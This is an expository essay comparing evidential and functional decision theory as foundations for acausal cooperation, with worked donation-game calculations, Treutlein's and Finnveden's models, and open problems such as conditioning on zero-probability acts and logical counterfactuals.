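# Why acausal cooperation researchers often prefer evidential to functional decision theory

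## Two ways to connect one agent's choice with another's

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or communicate with each other, and it relies on a link between their decisions. It is a topic in decision theory, the branch of philosophy about how an agent should choose. Agents who think alike tend to choose alike, so an agent deciding whether to help a similar stranger also learns something about whether the stranger will help. To work out how much that matters, a researcher needs an account of how one choice bears on another. Evidential decision theory connects the choices through conditional probabilities, whereas an agent using functional decision theory considers what would follow if a decision procedure that both agents run had a different output. Most of the detailed work on acausal cooperation uses the evidential account, even though the people who developed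 functional decision theory also want similar agents to cooperate.

A small game shows what is at issue. Two agents sit in separate rooms. Each may keep $1 or pay it, and whenever one pays, the other receives $10. They cannot talk, they play once, and each cares only about its own money. The net results for either agent are these:

| | The other pays | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$9 | −$1 |
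| Keep | +$10 | $0 |

The standard argument for keeping is that it is $1 better in both columns. If both agents accept this argument, they end with nothing when they could have had $9 each.

This donation game resembles one that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried on friends and colleagues and described in 1983. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives a simplified version in which twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without conferring. Each C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each person therefore gets $38 if everyone answers C, but only $5 if everyone answers D. Hofstadter thought that rational people facing the same problem would all reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that would be best if everyone chose it. He called this superrationality.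 Oesterheld prefers to base the argument on similar habits of thought rather than shared rationality, partly because people in real life have no guarantee that all the other players are rational.

If two agents are exact, deterministic copies in identical surroundings, each can infer from its own choice that the other will choose the same. A copy that has lost one childhood memory, or that reads its letter in a different font, will almost certainly still choose the same. The inference gradually weakens as the agents or their situations differ more, and Oesterheld remarks that even if he received such a letter himself, he would not regard his answer as settling what the others do.

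### Four decision theories and an exact copy

An agent's credence function, Cr, assigns probabilities to propositions, including propositions about the agent's own choices. Suppose an agent that has not yet decided gives probability 0.4 to both agents paying, 0.4 to both keeping, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed outcomes. The conditional probability of A given B is Cr(A and B) divided by Cr(B), provided that Cr(B) is above zero. So the probability that the other agent pays is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 given that this agent pays, and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 given that this agent keeps. The difference of 0.6 is the evidential dependence, d, of the other agent's choice on this agent's. The calculation uses no causal notion. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* lists this among the advantages of the evidential approach over the causal one, because probabilistic independence has a one-line definition,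 while philosophers as far back as Bertrand Russell have suspected that the concept of a cause is muddled.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. Facing an exact copy of itself, the agent is certain that the copy will make the same choice. It therefore expects to gain $9 if it pays and nothing if it keeps, so it pays.

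Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The agent's choice has no effect on the copy, so the agent holds fixed its probability p that the copy pays. Paying is then worth 10p − 1 dollars and keeping is worth 10p. Keeping is worth a dollar more whatever p is, so an agent that follows CDT keeps even when it knows that its copy will do the same. Many philosophers accept this conclusion. The usual test is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already filled a closed box or left it empty, depending on its forecast of the agent's choice. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers gave the causal answer and about 20% gave the opposite one, and specialists in decision theory leaned further towards the causal answer.

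Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and chooses as if it were setting that output wherever anything computes the function. In FDT, the link between two systems that compute the same function is called subjunctive dependence. *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, illustrates this with two pocket calculators. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees one display 4 for 2 + 2 knows what the other will display. In the donation game, an FDT agent reasons that if the function's output is "pay", both agents pay, and if it is "keep", both keep. It compares these outcomes and pays. The function has only one output for a given input, so one of the two suppositions must be mathematically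 false. Statements about what would be true if a computation had an output that it does not have are called logical counterfactuals, and they have no agreed general definition.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do upon each possible observation. It picks the policy that is best by its prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything. Dai's version evaluates each policy by conditioning on it. Choosing a policy by the prior makes little difference in the donation game, because the two agents observe nothing that distinguishes them. Conditional on a policy of paying, the copy pays too, so the UDT agent pays.

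EDT and FDT therefore recommend the same choice when the other agent is an exact copy, while CDT recommends a different one. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, writes that if two programs have identical source code, followers of EDT and FDT both cooperate, as do followers of some revised forms of CDT. EDT and FDT can recommend different choices when the other agent is only similar, as in the proposal that has drawn most researchers to the subject.

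### Why a large universe makes the question matter

That proposal is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that in a very large universe one should promote the values of distant agents whose choices are correlated with one's own. Oesterheld set it out in 2017 under the name of multiverse-wide superrationality. He thinks the donation game seldom arises in a pure form on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about their neighbours than their own choices provide. But the universe is probably vast, perhaps infinite, and most of it lies beyond any possible contact. Some of its inhabitants presumably reason about such problems much as people here do, but want other things. For example, one agent might care only about reducing suffering but live where little suffering is left. It can do one unit of good by its own standards, or a hundred units by the standards of agents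 elsewhere who value art, science and happy lives. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art might live among plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that it could easily relieve. If each takes the easier opportunity to serve the other's values, both do better than if each serves only its own, even though neither will ever find out what the other did.

Weak correlations can matter if they hold with enough agents. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us, and that our cooperating makes each of the rest 1% more likely to cooperate. If the rest number a billion, we should expect ten million more cooperators if we cooperate. It therefore matters for ECL whether a decision theory gives any weight to a 1% correlation. Close copies add little, because a close copy of an altruist already has nearly the same values, which leaves almost nothing to trade. Similarly,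 in Treutlein's model, an agent certain that all the others are of its own type has no gains from trade. ECL requires a correlation between agents who reason similarly enough for their choices to be linked but whose values differ enough for them to gain from trade.

A follower of CDT can obtain only some of these gains. If it knew that someone would copy it tonight and make the copies play the donation game tomorrow, it would have good causal reason to commit to donating before the copying. But distant civilisations are not copies of anyone's future self, and Oesterheld concludes that such commitments do not extend to them, except for a weaker version that might work across the branches of quantum mechanics on the many-worlds interpretation.

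### Garrabrant's three axes

Disputes between supporters of EDT and FDT tend to mix several separate disagreements. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, distinguished them in a conversation that his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up (Bensinger 2021, *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had asked for a case in which FDT and an updateless form of EDT give different verdicts. In the discussion that followed, Garrabrant described decision theories as positions on a cube with three axes: whether an agent evaluates its options with conditionals or counterfactuals, whether it updates on what it observes, and whether it identifies with a physical body or an algorithm.

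The LessWrong wiki entry *Evidential Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between conditionals and counterfactuals with two sentences about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, nobody else did" is a conditional, and anyone who knows that Kennedy died of gunshot wounds should reject it. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody else would have" is a counterfactual and may well be true. An EDT agent reasons with conditionals, and a CDT agent reasons with counterfactuals. On the usual reading, an FDT agent also reasons with counterfactuals, but it supposes a change in the output of Oswald's algorithm, whereas a CDT agent supposes a change in what Oswald physically did. For this reason, people on LessWrong usually class FDT as a special case of CDT.

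Updating is a separate matter, as Oesterheld's variation on Hofstadter's letter shows. A participant takes a postcard marked C to the post office, where a postal worker with an almost perfect record of forecasting these games says that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. An EDT agent that updates now has far better evidence about the others than its own choice could give it, so it changes its answer to D. But the postal worker has been telling every player something similar, and each has reasoned in the same way, which is why the forecasts come true. An agent that does not update picks the policy that looked best before anyone spoke to it, which is to send C whatever the postal worker says.

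The same thing can happen with no other players. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, an agent that updates on the result refuses because paying would only lose it $100, whether it reasons with conditionals or counterfactuals. Oesterheld favours not updating. Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher in the conversation with Carlsmith, was less sure. He asked which prior the agent should go back to, and whether realistic agents have a prior at all or only a series of half-coherent states of belief.

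The other question is what the agent takes itself to be. An agent that identifies with a body makes its choice in one place, while an agent that identifies with an algorithm chooses everywhere the algorithm runs. Demski thinks an agent should reason as if it controlled all of its instances, and he would further distinguish choosing an act for all of them from choosing a whole policy. Garrabrant considers the question of what the agent identifies with to be the core of FDT, and he suspects that most academic decision theorists have never seriously considered it.

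Textbook EDT and Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT differ on all three axes. The textbook EDT agent conditions, updates and thinks of itself as a physical thing. The FDT agent uses counterfactuals, does not update and thinks of itself as an algorithm. If FDT does better in some puzzle, any of the three differences could be responsible. The LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) makes this point about XOR blackmail, an extortion-letter puzzle that many readers take to refute EDT. The post argues that the puzzle counts against updating but gives little or no reason to stop using conditionals.

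Researchers on acausal cooperation who lean towards the evidential account prefer to compare policies by conditional probability rather than by counterfactuals. They can do this while thinking of themselves as algorithms and declining to update. Bensinger says that Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to allow this approach, and that they used a counterfactual version in their paper because it was easier to explain to philosophers. Soares says that he tried to make the formal definition general enough to include the conditional version, but admits that the emphasis was elsewhere. If FDT does include it, much of the disagreement with the evidential account disappears. The disagreement worth examining is with the counterfactual form of FDT, which is what most people mean by the name.

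### Who prefers which account

The literature on ECL is small. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, a reading list from the research group that published Oesterheld's paper, has entries for 2017 and 2018 and then for 2023 to 2025, and includes a notice that ECL is not currently a research priority for the group. So the claim that these researchers often prefer EDT describes a handful of people, whose commitment to it varies.

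Sylvester Kollin makes the most explicit argument for using conditional probabilities instead of logical counterfactuals, in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022). He argues that real agents only approximate their decision theory, each in its own way, so supposing a different output for one agent need not change anything about the other. He keeps the view of the agent as an algorithm and the updatelessness of UDT and FDT, and replaces only the logical counterfactuals. He also mentions Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which logical counterfactuals are supposed to give the better answer, and says he is unsure what to conclude from it.

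Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also clearly supports EDT, but he compares it with CDT rather than FDT. In one post he gave what he calls a basic argument for EDT. A later post, *EDT vs CDT 2* (Christiano, 2018), takes up a consideration against EDT that he had left out, the risk that an EDT agent will have to condition on something impossible. Some of what he says might carry over to FDT, since FDT in its usual form shares CDT's counterfactual "if", but that would take a further argument, and it would be wrong to list him as having rejected FDT on these grounds.

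Others have adopted EDT as a working assumption. Treutlein focuses on EDT without arguing against FDT. He writes that he believes his analysis also holds for other theories that take account of dependencies between similar agents, but that he will not discuss the matter. EDT does suit his analysis, which represents cooperation by what the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn calls a dependency equilibrium. This is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which each player's actions have the highest expected utility conditional on that player's taking them. The donation game has such an equilibrium in which both agents pay. Treutlein also mentions that a reader with any credence in EDT may have reason to take ECL seriously, because so much more is at stake if EDT is right. Lukas Finnveden, who has written several pieces on ECL, also begins from EDT. His *When does EDT seek evidence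 about correlations?* (2023) investigates which decision procedure an EDT agent would choose to turn itself into, which is a question about EDT's consequences rather than its merits relative to FDT.

Oesterheld, whose paper began the discussion, says in that paper that superrationality works in most non-causal decision theories and that he means to be impartial between them, although he reasons throughout in terms of correlation and his formulas are evidential. His *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* describes the subject as cooperation via alternatives to CDT and lists FDT, UDT and EDT in that order. Proponents of ECL who wrote introductions for newcomers in 2024 also took no side. They presented evidential and functional reasoning as alternative routes to cooperation with a near-copy, though they remarked that FDT lacks a clear formalisation and that what it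 implies about near-copies is partly guesswork.

Yudkowsky and Soares are on the other side. Dai reports that Yudkowsky prefers logical counterfactuals to logical conditionals. Soares acknowledges that he and Dai disagree on the same point. As Soares recalls, Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal diagrams for reasoning about impossible suppositions, and is holding out for an approach that conditions on a probability distribution over logical facts. Soares thinks this was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

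Dai returned to the subject in July 2026, in a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. He wrote that he knows of no strong arguments for preferring FDT to UDT, and asked to be corrected if he was wrong. As far as he recalled, the published papers on FDT had not tried to give any. He thought FDT had become more prominent because it appeared in an academic paper and Yudkowsky preferred it, and that its prominence then snowballed. Dai invented UDT, so he is hardly neutral, and he was comparing FDT with UDT, not with ordinary EDT, which updates. But he says that he and Yudkowsky differ over whether to use conditionals or counterfactuals, and in 17 years of following the debate he had not met a strong argument for counterfactuals.

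Garrabrant's view is harder to classify. In the 2021 conversation he called EDT "obviously philosophically correct", in the same way as Bayesian reasoning, and CDT an uglier theory that gives the same answers under ideal conditions. But conditions are never ideal, because an agent is part of the world it reasons about, and its beliefs, including those about itself, will not fit together as a perfect reasoner's would. Garrabrant thinks that CDT comes closer to having a structure that can reach the right answer despite such beliefs, and that an agent naively pretending to be an ideal reasoner is heading for catastrophe. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use EDT in practice, since the people weighing up ECL are not ideal reasoners either. He added that the choice between EDT and CDT might make little sense once an agent identifies with its algorithm in the right way.

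Demski told the group that EDT fails on Troll Bridge and that variants of FDT often succeed there. Later Nick Beckstead, also of Open Philanthropy, asked him how one could estimate, even in principle, how many extra votes a presidential candidate gets when one person decides to vote, beyond the obvious answer of one. Demski gave what he called the EDT answer, which is to ask how strongly one's decision correlates with other people's. He would then ask how much the correlation grows if one sets aside some of what one knows, and he expected it usually to grow a lot. He doubted that this would matter much for voting, because so few people let such considerations decide their vote that each of them should mostly act as if casting a single ballot.

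## Calculating the value of cooperating from conditional probabilities

One reason to prefer the evidential account is that an agent with a credence function needs only arithmetic to calculate the value of cooperating. The agent lists its own possible acts and those of the other agents, then uses its credence function to find the probability of each of the others' choices conditional on each of its own. For each of its acts, it multiplies the payoffs by these probabilities and adds the products. It then chooses the act with the largest total.

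The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* introduces the method with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student values passing after studying at 1 and failing after studying at −8. Without studying, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Mistakenly giving passing the same probability in both cases can make studying look pointless, because not studying is better whether the student passes or fails. If the student is 90% confident of passing after studying and 20% confident otherwise, studying is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6.

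The argument for keeping the dollar in the donation game has the same form, since keeping it is better whatever the other agent does. Followers of EDT and CDT agree about the student because studying both causes passing and makes it more probable. They disagree about the donation game because one agent's choice changes the probability of the other's without causing it.

### The threshold in the donation game

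Let p be the probability that the other agent pays given that this agent pays, and q the probability that the other pays given that this agent keeps. Paying is worth 10p − 1 dollars and keeping is worth 10q dollars. Since the evidential dependence d is p − q, paying beats keeping by 10d − 1 dollars, and the agent should pay exactly when d exceeds 0.1. With the earlier figures of p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, paying is worth $7 and keeping $2. If paying costs c and gives the recipient b, the threshold for d is c/b. In one version of the game that Finnveden uses, paying $1 gives the recipient only $3, so d has to exceed one third.

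Being confident that the other agent will pay is not in itself a reason to pay. An agent with p = 0.95 and q = 0.90 should keep, because keeping is worth $9 and paying is worth $8.50. An agent with p = 0.15 and q = 0.04 expects the other agent to keep either way, but it should still pay, because paying is worth $0.50 and keeping is worth $0.40.

A single number, d, is enough here because what an agent gives up by paying does not depend on what the other does. In many games, it does depend on that. In the textbook's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. A prisoner who is 80% confident that the partner will make the same choice expects 2.4 years from silence and 4 from confessing, so EDT recommends silence. But when the probability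 that the partner stays silent is 0.4 higher given silence than given a confession (d = 0.4), the better choice depends on the two probabilities themselves. If they are 100% and 60%, silence is better (one year against two). If they are 40% and zero, confessing is better (5 years against 5.2).

For many of his results, Treutlein assumes additive separability, meaning that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the agents. This assumption suits someone who wants to maximize total welfare across the universe, but not someone who cares about average welfare or who values a good less the more of it exists elsewhere. Such people can still calculate conditional expected utilities, though they need the whole joint distribution.

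### A million agents

Suppose a million agents each decide whether to pay $1 towards a public good, and each contribution is worth $0.001 to every agent. If everyone pays, each agent receives $1,000 in value for its $1. But an agent that counts only the causal effects of its own contribution expects to get back $0.001, so it keeps the dollar.

Now let d be 0.01 between this agent and each of the others. If it pays, the expected number of other contributors rises by 999,999 × 0.01, or about 10,000. Their contributions are worth about $10 to the agent, so paying leaves it about $9 better off in expectation. It would break even at a d of about 0.001. With a billion agents and the same benefit from each contribution, it would break even at a d of about 0.000001.

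The sum is the same whether the agent has a weak link with everyone or a perfect link with one agent in a hundred and none with the rest, provided that its choice is not evidence about how many such agents there are. Nor does the sum depend on how the others' choices relate to one another. The expected 10,000 extra contributors might be nearly certain, or they might come from a 1% chance that everybody switches together. An agent that cares only about expected money treats these cases alike, but a more cautious agent might not.

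Treutlein's general formula allows for agents with different values and circumstances, which he calls types. In slightly simplified notation, the conditional expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = u(a) + (n − 1) × Σ Cr(t′, a′ | a) × v(t′, a′)

Here u(a) is the act's own value to the agent, and n is the number of agents. The sum runs over every type t′ that another agent might have and every act a′ it might take. Each term multiplies the probability of that combination, given a, by its value to the agent, v. In the public-good case, u is −$0.999 for paying, and the agent's choice affects the second part only through d. Treutlein remarks that when n is large, the second part dominates and the agent can ignore what it produces for itself. For a single agent's choice, this holds only if the dependence does not shrink as fast as n grows. If d were one in a billion in the example with a million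 agents, the $1 cost of paying would outweigh the expected gain through d.

### Whom to help in a circle of three

When dependence runs in only one direction, the calculation can give a surprising answer about whom to help. In one of Finnveden's cases, Alice, Bob and Carol each have two buttons. Each button costs $1 to press and sends $3 to one of the other two. Alice thinks she has a good deal of influence on Bob's choice (d = 0.5) but none on Carol's. To the same degree, Bob thinks he influences Carol but not Alice, and Carol thinks she influences Alice but not Bob. Finnveden's list of these values gives Alice's influence on Carol as both 0.5 and 0. The 0.5 must be a misprint for Bob's influence on Carol, since his description says that Alice has little influence on Carol and Bob has a lot.

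Alice should help Carol, the person who can influence her. The corresponding act for Bob is to help Alice, so helping Carol is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to Alice. If Alice instead helped Bob, the person she can influence, the corresponding act for Bob would be to help Carol, the person he can influence. Alice would then be spending a dollar on evidence that Bob is sending money to someone else. Bob and Carol can reason in the same way, so each agent should help the one who can influence it. If all three do so, each pays $1 and receives $3.

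The case assumes that agents can't observe or predict each other's choices except by using their own choices as evidence. It also requires the chain of influence to form a loop. If Carol had no influence on Alice, Carol would gain nothing by helping anyone, and Bob would have little reason to expect her to act on reasoning like his. Finnveden thinks agents have such reasons to help only if the influence eventually loops back to them or the line of agents never ends.

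The $0.50 also depends on which of Bob's acts Alice pairs with which of hers. If she thought that her sending money to Carol made Bob more likely to send money to Carol rather than to her, she would expect to lose her dollar. She therefore needs a credence function that specifies the pairing before she can calculate anything. How she might acquire one is a separate problem, and the most developed answer is that she learns it.

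### Whether probabilities are better understood than causes

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supports EDT with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of utility, as well as with the clarity of EDT's definition of dependence. In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. An act's evidential expected utility is then the utility of the proposition that one performs it. A follower of EDT therefore always chooses an act at least as desirable as any other, whereas a follower of CDT must hold that it is sometimes rational to choose a less desirable one.

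Jeffrey's formula also gives the same result however the agent divides up the possibilities, as long as each one specifies everything the agent cares about. In the public-good case, an agent could go through the possible numbers of contributors or the other agents one by one, and would get the same value for contributing. Under CDT, the agent must first divide the possibilities into states that its act does not causally influence, which requires an account of what causes what.

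The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who wrote a book defending EDT, considers it the simpler theory because it ignores causal information. He thinks anyone who wants to add causal information should have to find cases where it leads to better recommendations. Critics of EDT have proposed many such cases, and much of the dispute is about whether EDT implies the recommendations they attribute to it.

Defenders of CDT consider EDT's lack of causal notions a flaw. They think the aim of choosing is to bring about good outcomes, and that followers of EDT merely choose what they would be glad to hear about. Someone who keeps the dollar for this reason will not be persuaded to pay by the fact that conditional probability is clearly defined. The argument from clarity has more force with people who already think one should pay when facing a copy and are choosing between EDT and FDT. For them, the alternative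 to conditional probability is the logical counterfactual, which is less well understood than causation.

Still, a clear definition of d is of limited use if the agent cannot get the conditional probabilities before it starts to choose, and Treutlein doubts that it always can. Two similar agents are each trying to work out what the other would do given each of their own possible choices, and each knows this about the other. How one agent commits itself to respond may affect what it should expect of the other. Treutlein concludes that an agent cannot cleanly separate forming the conditional beliefs from making the choice, and has to make some choices while it is still forming the beliefs. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, thought that this problem had received too little attention in writing on ECL, and connected it with his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans.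 Treutlein replies that people have to hold some beliefs about other agents anyway, and can try to improve them without having solved the whole problem.

### Acts the agent is certain not to take

Conditional probability is usually defined as a ratio, which is undefined when its denominator is zero. An agent that is certain it will pay assigns probability 0 to keeping, and so also to keeping while the other agent pays. The probability that the other agent pays given that the first keeps is then 0/0, so d is undefined and the first agent has no expected utility for keeping to compare with that of paying.

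Christiano's basic argument for EDT in *EDT vs CDT* (2018) leaves out this difficulty, but he took it up in his second post eleven days later. According to *A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT part 1*, a post from October 2018, the researcher Jessica Taylor had noticed the same gap in his argument and found a new way to deal with it.

MIRI researchers had already made the objection in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which considers a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. A sufficiently accurate description of that world gives probability 0 to every act except the one the agent will take, so EDT cannot compare the agent's options. Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that takes a description of a world and an agent within it and identifies the best act open to that agent. Making the agent uncertain about its own choice would partly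 solve the problem, but they find this unsatisfactory.

They also think the problem remains even when every act has some small probability. They describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best act, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset, so it may judge the best act to be worse than the inferior one. The conditional probability is now defined, but it reflects what might make the agent take the best act, which is irrelevant to what the act would achieve.

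One remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes each act at random with some small probability, often written ε. Every conditional probability then has a value. The drawback is that the agent sometimes does something foolish. Acausal cooperation adds another problem, since two agents that explore separately do so independently. Treutlein makes the related point that the choices of players who randomise would be independent without a randomising device correlated across the universe.

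In this example, two copies of an agent reason identically, but each has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what its reasoning recommends. The values below depend on how confident the agent is, before it acts, that the shared reasoning will recommend paying.

| Confidence that the reasoning ends in paying | Other pays, given this agent pays | Other pays, given this agent keeps | d |
|---|---|---|---|
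| 50% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

If the agent is 50% confident that it will pay, keeping is strong evidence that the shared reasoning ended in keeping, so the other agent probably keeps too. If it is 99.9% confident, the best explanation for keeping is that this agent alone has slipped, which is no evidence about what the other agent does. By then d is below 0.1 and the agent should keep. So an agent that becomes confident enough that it will pay loses its evidential reason to pay, even though it faces a copy. In this example, d is large because the agent is unsure what its reasoning will recommend, and the random slips only reduce d.

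An agent can avoid this result by conditioning on what its reasoning recommends rather than on what it physically does. The other agent then pays with probability 0.99 if the recommendation is to pay and 0.01 if it is to keep, so d is 0.98 in every row of the table. This suits an evidential agent that identifies with its algorithm, in Garrabrant's sense. But the agent must still give both recommendations nonzero probability. People deciding whether to cooperate usually do, so the problem is much less serious for them than for the ideal agent Soares and Fallenstein have in mind.

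Some arguments for EDT need the same assumption. *Dutch-Booking CDT* tries to construct a Dutch book against followers of CDT, which is a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together guarantee it a loss. In the discussion of the post, its author agrees that the argument does not cover acts of probability zero. A commenter also objected that the bets can change the probabilities they depend on. Suppose an agent expects to take a certain path only if a cosmic ray hits the agent. If someone offers the agent a large enough bet that pays out for taking that path unharmed, taking the path becomes its best option. The agent then no longer has reason to see taking the path as a sign of damage, so the next bet in the series no longer works.

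An agent can also imagine giving every act a positive probability, then take the limit as the probabilities of the acts it won't take shrink to zero. This way, it doesn't have to actually experiment with bad acts. Following Spohn, Treutlein uses such limits to define dependency equilibria. However, the answer can depend on how the probabilities shrink. Suppose two agents are both certain to keep. If each might have paid independently with probability ε, the other pays with probability ε whatever this agent does, so d is 0 however small ε becomes. If the two could only have paid together, the other certainly pays given that this agent pays, so d is 1. In both cases, the limit is certainty that nobody pays. Other ways of shrinking the probabilities can give any value of d between 0 and 1.

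This freedom lets Treutlein generalise a result of Spohn's that he compares to the folk theorems for repeated games. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own act while the others' acts stay fixed. Treutlein proves that any outcome that leaves no player worse off than in a Nash equilibrium, and at least one better off (a Pareto improvement), is a dependency equilibrium. Suppose the agents in the donation game may pay any amount up to $1, with every dollar worth ten to the recipient. If one pays the full dollar and the other pays 20 cents, they end up $1 and $9.80 ahead, respectively. This unequal arrangement is a dependency equilibrium, as an equal one would be, because each agent may believe that if it paid any other amount, the other would almost certainly pay nothing. So maximising conditional expected utility doesn't determine which deal the agents should settle on.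 Treutlein uses bargaining theory to select one, although agents in ECL never actually bargain.

The philosopher Alan Hájek, among others, treats conditional probability as basic rather than defining it as a ratio. An agent can then have a probability for B given A even when its probability for A is zero, and the ratio formula holds only when A has positive probability. Such an agent never needs to explore or choose a series of approximations. It can be certain that it will pay and still believe that, given that it keeps, its copy also keeps. Some people hope that this will also help EDT with Troll Bridge.

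The drawback is that the agent needs more than an ordinary assignment of probabilities to propositions. The probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes of the donation game don't determine what it believes given an act that it is certain not to take. The agent has to supply that belief separately, and the rules of probability leave it a lot of freedom. For these acts, EDT loses the advantage of deriving d from probabilities the agent already has. An agent that is certain to pay must decide what to believe about its copy supposing that it keeps, which is close to the question that an FDT agent answers with a logical counterfactual.

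## Calculating it from a shared decision function, and what is left undefined

An FDT agent works out what its copy would do from a graph of what depends on what. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state the rule as a formula. With F as shorthand for the output of the agent's own decision procedure, it is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(F = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, which covers mathematical facts, such as the value of 6288 + 1048, as well as ordinary ones. G is the graph, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. The agent's observations are x, the utility of the outcome is V, and E is the expected value. F is a variable in the agent's model that represents what this procedure returns given P, G and x. The procedure can safely refer to itself in this way because the agent needs to name its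 output but doesn't need to know its value, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. To apply do(F = pay), the agent sets F to "pay" and ignores whatever would normally determine it. It then follows the arrows leading out of F and recalculates every variable it reaches, leaving the others unchanged. An agent that conditioned on F = pay would also revise its beliefs about whatever might have led its procedure to return "pay". A CDT agent uses the same operator but sets its physical act instead of F. In FDT, the observation x only determines which output the agent sets. The agent does not condition on x, so the formula is updateless.

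### The formula applied to an exact copy

In the donation game against an exact copy, arrows run from F to the agent's act and the copy's act, and from both acts to V. Setting F therefore changes both acts, so the agent compares $9 with nothing and pays. A CDT agent sets only its own act, and no arrow leads from that act to the copy's.

The calculation still works if the copies are slightly unreliable and each has an independent 1% chance of doing the opposite of F's output. Setting F to "pay" is then worth 0.99 × $10 − 0.99 × $1 = $8.91, and setting it to "keep" is worth 0.01 × $10 − 0.01 × $1 = $0.09. These values do not depend on how confident the agent is that it will pay. An evidential agent that conditions on the output of its reasoning gets the same values, but the FDT agent can evaluate do(F = keep) even when it is certain that F is "pay", because it never divides by the probability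 of F = keep. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this an advantage over EDT, under which an agent with sufficiently extreme prior beliefs might do anything, whatever it knows about the world.

### What the modeller has to supply

Drawing the arrows was easy because the two agents run the same program. In other cases, someone has to work out where the arrows go. Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done the same for the wider kind of dependence that FDT needs. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Their formula takes the graph as an input.

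Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, imagine an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They would like the graph to have arrows to the opponent's act from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. In the donation game, paying is then worth $7 and keeping $2, as in the evidential calculation. Without the arrow from the algorithm, the opponent's probability of paying stays fixed, so the recommendation changes to keeping, which is $1 better. Soares and Fallenstein don't know how a reasoner would find such arrows in general. It would have to recognise its own algorithm even if the opponent's version was disguised or written in another programming language. It would also need to know how a change in its output affects algorithms that correlate with its own without referring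 to it.

The modeller also needs a rule for what follows from a false mathematical statement. If the function returns "pay", then "F = keep" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". In ordinary logic, everything follows from a falsehood, including both that the copy pays and that it keeps. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, compares this with proof by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction, and concludes that the supposition is false. An FDT agent also supposes something false, but has to stop drawing consequences well before reaching a contradiction.

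Some impossible suppositions do seem to have sensible consequences. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, which roughly means that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P = NP were true, much of the internet's cryptography would fail. That statement would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP, though formally it would be no more valid than the statement that if P = NP were true, the cryptography would survive.

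Finally, the modeller needs a way to tell whether two physical processes compute the same function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) describes two calculators that are identical except that one shows a minus sign wherever the other doesn't. They compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning on both, but the same function if users of the second calculator read a minus sign as marking a positive number. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which function a calculator is computing. Demski replied that he needs such facts anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. But he agreed that, on most accounts of computation, each physical process runs far too many algorithms at once.

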